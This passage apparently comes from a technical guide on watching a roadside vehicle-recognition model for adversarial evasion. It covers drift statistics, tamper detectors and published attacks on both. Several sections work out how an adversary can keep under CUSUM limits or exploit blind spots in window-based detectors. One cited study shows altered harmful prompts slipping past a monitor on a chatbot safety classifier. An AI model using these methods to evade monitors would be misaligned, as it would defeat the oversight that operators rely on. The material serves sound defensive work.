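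Query monitors suit remote face checks better, because every attempt passes through the operator's software. But an honest applicant in a dark room may submit the same face five times, so similarity between attempts is poor evidence of probing on its own. Comparing attempts across applicants could be more useful, because one face appearing under several names is harder to explain innocently than one person who keeps trying.

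A roadside sensor or a drone camera receives no queries. The roadside operator could run Blacklight on its own photographs, but the same road and barrier appear in every one, so the monitor would probably flag ordinary traffic constantly. Any comparison has to focus on the vehicle.

### Trial runs on the road

An adversary can still probe such a camera by driving altered vehicles past it. Li, Shan and colleagues cite research showing that repeated-query attacks are feasible in the physical world. Road trials are much slower than online ones, so the adversary makes fewer and larger changes. The clearest sign of probing is a new feature that appears on a few vehicles, then spreads if those vehicles get through or disappears if they don't.

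In the roadside example, the adversary's test of ten repainted trucks is too small to stand out from the daily variation in flags. The operator can notice the trucks much more easily by comparing each one with its earlier photographs, matched by number plate.

| Sign of a trial run | What the operator has to log |
|---|---|
| A truck's score drops sharply between two passes in similar weather | Plate, score and weather for every pass, flagged or not |
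| Several trucks gain the same new feature within a week | A description of each truck's paint, covers and stickers |
| One truck passes several times in a day and looks different each time | Time and a photograph of each pass |
| A new look appears on a few trucks, then on many after police let them through | First date of each new look, and which trucks police stopped |

An alarm for every changed truck would be too many. Suppose that five trucks a day pass with a feature they lacked last time, for harmless reasons, and that these changes fall evenly into 50 kinds, such as blue tarpaulins or striped panels. That makes 35 alarms a week, while the operator's staff can investigate about ten from all monitors together. If the monitor waits until three trucks gain the same feature within a week, chance alone would produce about 1.7 alarms a week. (Each kind appears 0.7 times a week on average,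 and the chance of three or more is 3.4%.)

The third of the adversary's ten trucks to pass would trigger this alarm. If its workshop can repaint ten trucks a day, the remaining 70 will take a week, so the operator would have several days' warning before the repainting made it miss 48 targets a day. A trial with two trucks would not trigger the alarm. Neither would a trial spread thinly over several cameras, unless the operator pools the records from all of them, as Blacklight pools queries from all accounts. False number plates would hide the drop in a truck's score, but not the new feature if many trucks share it.

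Harmless changes also come in groups. A haulage company that repaints its fleet will set off the alarm, though a phone call to the registered owner should explain the change. The striped trucks in Ukraine are harder to judge. A second pattern appeared within days of the first, and the two could have been trial runs or the work of different crews painting what they liked.

The detection rates for Blacklight and its successors come from submitted pictures, so they don't measure how often an operator would catch a trial on the road. The operator can measure this by staging its own trial attacks, sending three trucks with the same new sticker past the camera over a few days and checking whether anyone asks about them.

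## Watching the whole stream for change

An adversary who repaints all 80 trucks at once, without a trial run, gives the operator no early warning. The change may still show up when the operator compares recent traffic as a whole with the reference period, the stretch of normal operation already on record. This comparison needs no ground truth because it uses only what the system records for every vehicle. For the same reason, it can show that something has changed but not whether the model is now wrong.

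### What to compare

The operator can compare the raw pictures, the features that the model calculates from them, the scores, or the number of flags. (A neural network turns each picture into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers before it produces a score, and these numbers are its internal features.)

| Data | Roadside example | What it shows well | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Brightness, file size, vehicles per hour | A dirty lens, a faulty camera, a pattern laid over every picture | 80 repainted trucks barely change the averages |
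| Internal features | The model's list of numbers for each vehicle | New kinds of vehicle and unusual combinations | Takes more computing, and an alarm is hard to explain |
| Scores | 10,000 scores a day, most of them low | A group of vehicles sliding towards the threshold | A truck that evades the model well scores like any harmless car |
| Flags | The daily total | A loss of targets | The total also falls for innocent reasons |

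### Adding up the daily shortfalls

The daily total of flags is the easiest quantity to monitor. If the operator compares each day with reference days that had the same weekday and similar weather, the typical daily variation falls from 25 flags to about 17. That is roughly the square root of the usual total of 278, which is the variation chance alone would produce if vehicles arrived independently. The repainting cuts the total from 278 to 230. A fall of 48 is 2.8 standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large about once a year.

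One low day proves little, but several in a row are harder to explain by chance. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them together:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (278 − x_t) − 24)

Here x_t is the number of flags on day t and S_t is the running sum. The 24 is the allowance, the daily shortfall that the operator tolerates. Any day with more than 254 flags pulls the sum down, but never below zero. The operator investigates when the sum passes a limit, here 67. The allowance is half of the fall that the operator wants to catch, and the limit is four standard deviations. With some day-to-day variation added, the first days might look like this:

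| Day | Flags | Shortfall minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repainting | 285 | −31 | 0 |
| Before the repainting | 262 | −8 | 0 |
| Repainted, day 1 | 236 | +18 | 18 |
| Repainted, day 2 | 224 | +30 | 48 |
| Repainted, day 3 | 231 | +23 | 71, alarm |

By then the adversary has got about 144 extra trucks past the camera.

The allowance and limit are usually chosen by the average run length, which SAS, the statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals a problem. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, uses an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five standard deviations, which gives a false alarm about every 465 samples when the chart tracks both rises and falls. For falls alone, the figure is about 930. In the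 roadside example, these settings give an allowance of 8.5 and a limit of 85.

The next table gives the approximate average number of days to an alarm for both CUSUMs, and for a simple rule that raises an alarm on any day with at least 51 flags too few (three standard deviations):

| Trucks repainted | Flags lost per day | Simple daily rule | Allowance 24, limit 67 | Allowance 8.5, limit 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
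| 80 | 48 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 30 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| 30 | 18 | 38 | 130 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 250 | Decades | 80 |
| None | 0 | 740 | Centuries | 930 |

The simple rule detects a large, sudden fall as well as either CUSUM does. A CUSUM is better at finding small falls that last, but only if its allowance is small. An allowance of 24 suits an operator who cares only about big attacks and wants almost no false alarms. The smaller allowance is better for most operators, since one false alarm every two and a half years is negligible against a budget of ten a week.

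These averages assume that days are independent and that the reference period describes them well. If nearby roadworks lower traffic for a month, both CUSUMs will raise an alarm and keep doing so until someone corrects the expected total.

### The same fall without an attack

The calculation does not depend on why the number of flags fell. If 53 fewer targets use the road each day, the total also drops to about 230, and the CUSUM raises its alarm on the same day with the same sum. The operator has learned that there are 48 fewer flags a day and should find out why.

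An adversary can also hide the fall in flags by sending 53 decoy trucks a day, which adds about 48 flags and brings the total back to 278. Reviewers would then find 146 false flags instead of 98, so the operator should run a second CUSUM on the number of false flags.

### Comparing the scores

The flag total only counts how many scores reach the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, compares the whole range of scores. For every possible score x, the operator works out the share of vehicles that scored x or lower in the reference period and the share that did so recently. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

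D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

On an ordinary day 97.22% of vehicles score below the threshold, and after the repainting 97.70% do, a gap of 0.0048. With a long reference period, chance produces a gap above about 1.36/√n on one day in twenty, where n is the number of recent vehicles. For a day's 10,000 vehicles, that limit is 0.0136. Even if all 80 repainted trucks went from the highest possible score to the lowest, the gap would be 0.008. The operator would need about eight days of traffic for the limit to fall to 0.0048.

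Narrowing the comparison helps a great deal. Suppose the registration records show that 1,000 of the day's vehicles are trucks. The same 48 trucks now open a gap of 0.048, just above the limit of 0.043 for a sample of that size, so a single day may be enough. (The 53 missing targets would open a gap of about 0.04, so the test does not tell the two causes apart either.)

The KS test works well when a change affects a sizeable share of the inputs and the operator doesn't know in advance what it will look like. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed and detects changes in their spread as well as their average. It works poorly for rare targets in heavy traffic unless the operator first divides the traffic into groups.

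### Comparing the internal features

A KS test handles one number at a time. Running one on each internal feature misses changes in how features occur together. Suppose a tenth of trucks have carried supermarket livery and a tenth have travelled at night, but few have done both. If the adversary's trucks now do both, while other trucks happen to do each less often, both shares can stay at a tenth, and the separate tests will miss the change.

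A kernel two-sample test compares the combinations. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two lists of numbers are, with 1 for identical lists and values near 0 for very different ones. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is:

MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(r, s)

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here r and r′ are two different vehicles from the reference period, s and s′ are two recent ones, and σ sets how quickly likeness falls with distance. If vehicles from the two periods resemble each other as much as vehicles within each period do, the terms cancel. If the average likeness is 0.60 within the reference period, 0.62 within the recent traffic and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.22. To judge whether that is large, the operator pools all the vehicles, divides them at random into two groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this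 perhaps 1,000 times. If the traffic has really changed, the original value should exceed nearly all of the values from the random groups.

The test is useful for detecting changes that don't show up in the score, such as trucks with a strange new covering that the model still scores low. Its disadvantages are that the computation grows with the square of the number of vehicles and that an alarm doesn't identify which vehicles caused it.

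### What experiments have found

The more often an operator repeats a test, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated data streams without drift and tested each one 81 times as it grew, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. About 23% of the streams produced at least one false alarm. If each test had used a separate batch of data, the figure would have been 98%.

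They then tried to detect real changes while limiting false alarms. They trained a simple model to read nine of the ten handwritten digits and showed it 1,000 pictures of those nine, followed by 1,000 in which the missing digit also appeared. The monitor received only the model's confidence in its best guess. After each new picture, it split the stream into before and after at every point and compared the largest difference between the two parts with a limit that rose over time. They ran this 50 times for each of eight choices of missing digit.

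One version kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%, another had a rate of about 10%, and monitors without the rising limit did far worse. The monitors usually found the change, but they took longer when the new digit made up only a quarter of the pictures or arrived gradually. The model was sometimes more confident about the unknown digit than about the ones it knew, so an operator who watches only for falling confidence can miss a change. After an alarm, the method picked out up to ten suspicious pictures, and in many scenarios at least 60% of these showed the new digit. A roadside reviewer would then not have to search thousands of photographs.

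Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how many images a test needs to detect a change. They used 49,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs as the reference. To simulate change, they added noise to other photographs, rotated them, shrank them, applied adversarial attacks, or replaced them with photographs of unfamiliar things. They gave each detector a window of recent images. The table shows how often the detectors ranked a changed window above an ordinary one, averaged over all the changes, for one widely used network. Guessing would score 50%.

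| Images in the window | KS test on the model's class probabilities | MMD on internal features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 75% |
| 50 | 87% | 87% |
| 100 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% |

MMD did better than KS with very little data but worse with plenty. This may be partly because MMD needs so much computation that the researchers had to restrict its reference to 1,000 images. Their own method counts how many images in the window exceed each of ten confidence levels and compares the counts with bounds calculated in advance. It reached 95% with 50 images. With a simulated reference of a million images, it took less than a thousandth of a second per decision, while KS took 95 seconds.

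In these tests the researchers altered every image in the changed window, whereas the adversary in the roadside example alters 80 vehicles in 10,000, or 0.8%.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how much that share matters for classifiers that screen messages to chatbots for harmful requests. In the main experiment, 500 harmless messages were followed by 300 of a different kind, most of them harmful. A KS monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first ones. Leong tested every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change, 20 random orderings and the two window lengths, 800 runs in all.

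The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but in 106 of them the alarm came too early or a parallel stream without any change also set one off, so the detection rate was 86.8%. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 messages, ranging from 24 to 94 depending on the classifier and the kind of change. No classifier gave the shortest delay for all five kinds of change, so an operator who replaces the model has to set up the monitor again.

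A separate simulation mixed the altered messages into ordinary ones. To catch 80% of the changes, the KS monitor needed at least 20% of the messages to be altered. A CUSUM caught the same share with 4% altered, after about 930 messages. At 12%, the CUSUM caught every change in about 88 messages, while the KS monitor caught 55% in about 1,420. Leong drew the altered scores from a simplified distribution and started each detector exactly when the change began, so the results overstate how well all the detectors perform. Even so, the roadside attack's share of the stream is below 4% when the operator watches all vehicles and reaches 8% when the operator watches only trucks.

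The CUSUM may be less reliable on real traffic than in the simulation. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless messages with a mixture that included programming questions and creative writing, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting its threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The CUSUM's false alarm rate barely rose in one run, but in another it raised false alarms constantly, and Leong makes no claim about which result is right.

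The most important result for evasion comes from a small test with 22 harmful messages. An attacker had computed alterations to each one until one classifier scored it as harmless. The monitor on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because successfully altered messages scored about the same as ordinary harmless ones. The monitor on another classifier's scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs, because that classifier rated the same messages as much more suspicious than normal traffic. These numbers are rough, since four of the 22 messages lost their alterations when the software cut long messages short, but the cause applies to any recognition system. If a repainted truck scores 0.02 among thousands of cars that also score 0.02, the only trace in the scores is a missing high score.

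### Drift that two-window tests cannot detect

Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, such as this week and last week. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that many such detectors miss certain changes no matter how much data they get or how good their statistical test is.

Let P be ordinary traffic and Q be traffic that includes the repainted trucks. At time t the traffic is a mixture:

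D_t = (1 − f(t)) × P + f(t) × Q

The number f(t), between 0 and 1, is the share of Q at time t. The mixture in a window depends only on the average of f over that window, so no test can tell two windows apart if their averages match. The detector therefore misses the change entirely if the averages match in every pair of windows it compares. Hinder and colleagues also proved the converse, that with unlimited data and a test that responds to any difference between two distributions, a detector can miss only these changes.

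Which changes qualify depends on how the detector chooses its windows:

| What the detector compares | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The last seven days with the seven before | Any pattern that repeats every seven days |
| The last seven days with a fixed reference period | A pattern that repeats every seven days and has the same average as the reference period |
| The last seven days with everything before them | Changes during the first reference window, if traffic then stays constant at their average |

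For instance, if the adversary's repainted trucks drive only on Mondays and Tuesdays, every seven-day window contains exactly two such days, so a detector that compares adjacent weeks finds no difference once the pattern is established. It could catch the first such week, but the shortfall would be only 96 flags, and the difference between two weekly totals typically varies by about 64.

The researchers tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, using a kernel test with windows of 100 points and repeating each set-up 500 times. The results matched the predictions with one exception. The test missed the change in a stream with a repeating pattern when the fixed reference was 100 points long, but found it easily when the reference was 150 points long. Operators can therefore run several detectors with different window lengths, because all of them would have to miss a change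 for it to go unnoticed. Detectors that look for change within a single window, without comparing two, are not open to this kind of evasion.

An operator can also use the blind spot on purpose. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand varies by day of the week. With one-day windows they mostly detected weekends, but with one-week windows they mostly detected the leak. A roadside operator would choose weekly windows for the same reason, but would then miss an adversary who keeps to a weekly timetable.

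Comparing the stream with a fixed reference period that contains no evasion gives the strongest protection. The average share of repainted trucks in that period is zero, and later shares can't be negative, so any repainting raises the average. With unlimited data and a test that registers the paint, the operator would detect it. But with 80 trucks among 10,000 vehicles, an adversary can hide repainted trucks in the ordinary variation.

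### What a patient adversary gains

Suppose the adversary repaints one truck a day for 80 days, and the expected number of daily flags falls by 0.6 each day. The expected drop from one week to the next is then about 29 flags. A detector that compares each week with the one before, with an alarm limit of three standard deviations (191 flags), will probably never raise an alarm, though by the end the adversary is getting 48 extra trucks a day past the camera. A CUSUM that measures against the original reference period, with an allowance of 8.5 and a limit of 85, would raise an alarm after about 30 days.

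Ordinary traffic also changes, so a fixed reference period eventually produces constant alarms. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, which solves that problem but makes a slow adversary harder to detect. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes the worst case in an industrial plant, where an intruder changes sensor readings so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector reacts, and the system then retrains on the false readings as normal data. The operator can run one detector with a rolling reference to catch sudden changes and another with a fixed reference to catch slow ones, and update the fixed reference only after people have checked a random sample of vehicles.

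An adversary can also work in bursts. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attackers who strike for a while, then wait for the CUSUM to fall before they strike again. It warns that a high limit, which operators choose to avoid false alarms, gives them more room. With an allowance of 24 and a limit of 67, the adversary can send all 80 repainted trucks each day for two days, which raises the sum to 48, then keep them off the road for two days while it returns to zero. That averages 24 extra missed trucks a day, the same as the allowance. With an allowance of 8.5 and a limit of 85, two days of attack raise the sum to 79, which takes about ten quiet days to return to zero, so the average drops to 8 a day. Over a year, the adversary gets roughly 8,800 extra missed trucks with the first settings and 2,900 with the second.

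These are upper limits, because the calculation leaves out chance. To stay just below an alarm limit, an attacker has to know the current sum. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out that even an attacker who knows the allowance and the limit would also need every observation since the detector started. The roadside adversary knows none of this and would have to leave a wide margin. Keeping the settings and the daily totals secret has no downside for the operator.

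Frequent false alarms also give attackers cover. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden attacks", which raise alarms exactly as often as the detector normally raises false ones. If a monitor normally produces three false alarms a week, staff will see nothing odd in a week with three alarms, even if an attack caused all of them.

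### Attacks on the classifier and the drift detector together

Malware researchers have tested whether an attacker can evade both a classifier and the monitor that watches it. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of a neural network trained on Windows programs. They altered the feature values of malware until the network rated it harmless, and then measured how far the network's outputs had moved from those for unaltered malware. Their measure was the population stability index, or PSI, which sorts the scores into bins:

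PSI = Σ (c_b − r_b) × ln(c_b / r_b)

Here r_b is the share of reference scores in bin b, and c_b is the share of current scores in that bin. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates negligible change and a value above 0.25 indicates serious change.

| Largest change allowed per feature | Malware rated harmless | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 22.4% | 0.33 |
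| 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.51 |

Only the visible attacks had much success. The 3.1% may be little more than the malware that the network missed anyway. Acharya and Zhang also added penalties to the attack to keep the altered malware close to the original. At the largest change in the table, one penalty lowered the PSI to 0.38 but cut the success rate to 53%. Another brought the PSI down to 0.08 and the success rate back to 3%.

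This result is less reassuring for operators than it looks, because it comes from comparing only malware with altered malware. An operator doesn't know which files are malicious and has to compare all current traffic with all earlier traffic. In the roadside example, a PSI calculated from the shares of flagged and unflagged vehicles is about 0.001 after the repainting, far below any alarm level, even though a quarter of the targets are no longer flagged.

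Other detectors rank individual files by how much they differ from the training data, so that analysts can check the top of the list. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked two of these detectors, CADE and Transcendent, along with the classifier they protect. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier rated the malware harmless and the detector did not rank the file among the 500 most unusual. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models. For the Windows programs, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the file.

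Against the classifier alone, larger changes generally helped. On the Windows programs, the success rate rose from 78% with the smallest permitted changes to 100% with the largest. With CADE in place, success could fall as the changes grew. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class:

anomaly score = |d − m| / (b × m)

Here d is the file's distance from the centre, m is the median distance for training files of that class, and b is a constant. A heavily altered file may lie deep in the classifier's "harmless" region but far from every real harmless program, which puts it near the top of the list.

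Transcendent, in the version tested, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. Heavily altered files were better at evading it, because a file far on the harmless side looks like a very typical harmless program. This is a reason to prefer a detector that measures distance from real examples. A truck with bold stripes might lie far from the model's boundary, but it would also lie far from every ordinary car.

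CADE can also partly resist attacks that poison its training data. Yang and colleagues let the attacker add harmless programs carrying a hidden mark, so that malware with the same mark would later pass. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. The detector had to tell them all apart and ran out of room near the centre of the harmless class, so it placed marked files further out, where they looked unusual.

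All of these results depend on how many files analysts check, since checking fewer would let more altered files through. In this study they examined 500 of the 6,212 Windows programs that arrived in a month, about 8%. The same share of the roadside traffic would be 800 vehicles a day, nearly three times as many as the reviewers already handle.

Comparing whole streams is unlikely to catch an adversary who needs only one vehicle to get through. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack on models that keep adjusting themselves to new data. Earlier attacks made a model misclassify every member of a class, which distorts the overall pattern of its predictions. This one affects only inputs that carry a particular trigger and leaves that pattern close to normal. One successfully disguised truck reduces the operator's flags by 0.6 a day, and no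 CUSUM setting will detect a drop that small.

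## Screening single inputs for tampering

To catch a single disguised truck, the operator has to judge its photograph on its own. Researchers have built many detectors that do this. They run alongside the recognition model and give each input a second score for how likely it is that somebody tampered with it. They need no ground truth and no record of the vehicle's earlier passes, but each relies on the assumption that tampered inputs differ from ordinary ones in a particular way.

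### Simplifying the picture

Calculated alterations are often fragile. A pattern of faint pixel changes may lose its effect when software rounds the colours or smooths the picture, whereas an ordinary photograph of a truck should get the same answer either way. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on this difference. It runs the model on the original picture and on a simplified copy, then adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

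score(x) = Σ |p_c(x) − p_c(simplified x)|, summed over all classes c

The score runs from 0 to 2. If the model rates a tampered photograph 90% car and 10% truck, and its simplified copy 20% car and 80% truck, the score is 1.4. If simplifying an ordinary photograph lowers its car rating from 90% to 85%, the score is 0.1.

Rounding colours removes faint changes spread over the whole picture, and smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels. Xu and colleagues therefore apply several simplifications and keep the highest score. The detector caught about 85% of successful attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They aimed for a false alarm rate below 5%, and the actual rates were 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.3% on ImageNet. The detector caught only 21% and 43% of the attacks made with one of the oldest and simplest methods, probably because that method makes larger changes.

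Repainting a truck is also a large change. The new paint is still visible after software rounds the image's colours, so the model will probably make the same mistake on the original and rounded images, and the score will stay near zero.

Attackers can also plan for the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an attack that defeated an early version of the detector by searching for alterations that fooled the model and kept the score below the threshold. Xu and colleagues repeated that attack on handwritten digits with a stricter threshold. It succeeded 68% of the time, but often with changes that a person would notice at once, and it almost never succeeded when they limited the size of the changes. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that existing attacks, run at higher strength, could get past the combined detector with little visible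 distortion.

### Distance from known examples

A detector can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data, which is the usual way to screen for out-of-distribution inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this distance in the model's internal features:

distance(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

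Here f(x) is the list of features for the input, μ_c is the average of that list over the training examples of class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the squared number of standard deviations from the class average. If trucks average 5.0 on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, a vehicle at 6.5 has a distance of 9 from the truck average.

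The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that tampered inputs fall outside every cloud. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, it caught 95.8% of one strong type of calculated attack. The assumption suits the roadside operator better, because the features of a zebra-striped truck may lie far from those of every ordinary truck and car even though nobody calculated its pattern.

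Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a similar detector, based on feature distance, on pictures that resemble decoys. Borji altered photographs until people could hardly recognise them, while the model kept its original label with full confidence. Detectors that rely on the model's confidence flagged none of these pictures, while the feature-distance detector flagged all of them at a false alarm rate of 5%.

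Borji then changed the attack to also keep the feature distance small. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, and at least 99% of the pictures kept their label. The same pictures evaded a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker needed to know only that the operator used a detector of this type. The detector also did worse on a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, where it flagged only 43–50% of the pictures even when the attacker did not try to evade it.

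### Rebuilding the picture

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, compare the model's answer on a picture with its answer on a reconstruction. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it, makes the reconstruction. They trained theirs to produce pictures that get the same class probabilities from the model as the originals, even if the result looks like noise to a person. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

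score(x) = Σ p_c(x) × ln(p_c(x) / p_c(rebuilt x)), summed over all classes c

If the classifier's rating of a picture drops from 90% car to 20% car after reconstruction, the picture scores about 1.15. A drop from 90% to 85% scores about 0.01. The assumption is that an alteration calculated for one picture loses its effect on a reconstruction that looks very different.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's ROC-AUC (the chance that it ranks a tampered picture above an ordinary one) was 0.93 and 0.89 for two strong attacks by someone who knew only the model. It fell to 0.77 and 0.73 when the attacker also knew the detector. These lower figures may still overstate the detector's performance. Those attacks were designed to make the model misclassify the reconstruction, and its accuracy on the altered pictures themselves fell only from 93% to about 91–92%. An attacker who wanted a truck to pass would need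 the model to misclassify the altered picture itself.

The score also rises when noise, blur or a change in brightness causes the model to make a mistake. That helps an operator who wants to know about any kind of error, but an alarm on a foggy night is weak evidence of tampering.

### Patches that dominate a decision

A sticker or printed panel covers a small part of the picture but can determine the model's answer. Some detectors look for this imbalance with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture influences the answer. *SpaNN* (2025) applies a range of cut-offs to the map instead of a single one. Other detectors mask parts of the picture and run the model again. If the model finds no vehicle until the software masks the roof, something on the roof was probably hiding it from the model.

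SpaNN's developers trained patches to fool an object detector and evade SpaNN at the same time. Although the attack targeted only SpaNN, SpaNN's detection rate stayed higher than those of the other patch detectors. Two of the others did much worse than their developers had reported. The attack also weakened a detector that masks parts of the picture. Masking doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, but this detector was still vulnerable because it detects a patch only through the patch's effect on the model.

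*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares many such defences and reports that attackers who knew the defence easily bypassed one called SAC, while another, PAD, remained largely unaffected. An attacker could bypass a defence that looks for rough pixels by using a smooth patch, since a smooth patch can still work. A defence is harder to evade if it relies on something the patch needs in order to work.

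*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) identifies unfamiliar patches as another weakness, and Van Etten's patch detector failed on two designs unlike those in its training data. The assumption that a small area dominates the decision fails when an attacker repaints a whole truck.

### Attackers who know the detector

New detectors often look good because their developers test them on attacks designed without the detector in mind. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. The tests considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type and how it was trained but doesn't have the finished detector.

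Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One that had caught 99% of simple attacks caught 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another worked on handwritten digits only because the borders of those pictures are almost always black and the attacks had left faint marks there. On colour photographs, it found no difference between originals and altered copies.

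For the attacker with complete knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the model and the detector into one function. If the model has N classes, the merged function has an extra one for "tampered":

G(x)_i = Z(x)_i, for i from 1 to N

G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) × max_j Z(x)_j

Z(x)_i is the model's raw score for class i, and D(x) is above zero when the detector flags the input. The extra class in G therefore gets the highest score exactly when the detector flags the input, so an ordinary attack that pushes G into any wrong class except the extra one both fools the model and evades the detector. Against the detector this function was designed for, the attack always succeeded, and the changes to the pictures were only about 10% larger than without a detector.

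Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors with attacks tailored to each one. The most resistant detector ran the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. Attackers had to make changes about five times larger to get past it on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still too faint to see. Carlini and Wagner advised developers to test against attackers who know the detector, and to report how many attacks the detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%.

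Testing a defence with attacks tailored to it is hard to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen newer defences whose developers had already tried such attacks. They concluded that this testing cannot be automated because each defence needs its own attack.

Recent detectors show the same gap. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: the total evidence in the model's raw scores, how small a change to its features would alter the decision, and whether the answer changes when software mirrors or crops the picture. Against fixed attacks, it had a better average ROC-AUC than 15 other detectors on each of four networks, but its ROC-AUC for individual attacks ranged from 54% to 76% (guessing would give 50%).

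Gursoy and Mansard also measured the share of pictures an attacker could get misclassified without detection, at a false alarm rate of 5%. An attacker who ignored the detector succeeded with 16–77% of pictures, depending on the network, and one who targeted it succeeded with 86–99%. They conclude that their detector is not robust to attackers who know about it.

Hardening a detector can help a little. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a hardened detector that learns what is normal from a few examples. On its best dataset, an attacker who knew the whole system reduced its ROC-AUC from 97.7% to 67.1%. On another, ROC-AUC fell to 55.4%.

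A truck owner cannot adjust individual pixels, so these results are a worst case for the roadside system. But an adversary could come closer to that worst case by practising on a similar public model, and Borji's result suggests that they would not need a copy of the operator's own detector.

### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt impressive detection results. Suppose a detector is robust to changes of size ε. That means it accepts the original photograph and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Anyone with such a detector could use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

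1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all pictures within distance ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that picture.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has changed the photograph by no more than ε/2. The original photograph is then within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds a picture. Any picture it finds is also within ε/2 of the input, and therefore within ε of the original. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the picture's label must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

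If a detector handles changes of 8/255, for example, there must be a classifier that handles changes of 4/255 equally well. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The results that Lee and colleagues reported for the feature-distance detector implied a CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 81% accuracy under changes of 10/255, when the best known reached 59%. Classifiers have improved since, but the most robust one in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 75.28% under smaller changes of 8/255. Lee and colleagues had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr's calculation assumes their results hold against every attack. It is more likely that a better attack would defeat the detector than that Lee and colleagues had made an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

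The proof does not rule out strong detectors. The classifier it constructs has to search every nearby picture, which is far too slow to be practical with a neural network, and such slow classifiers could conceivably be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr knows of no way to achieve that, and existing evidence suggests that robustness depends more on the amount of training data than on computing power.

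The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't have this property, so the result does not extend to patches. The result also isn't evidence against checks that use information from outside the picture, such as comparing a truck's colour with its registration record. Such a check could work very well without implying anything implausible about image classifiers.

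### The base-rate problem

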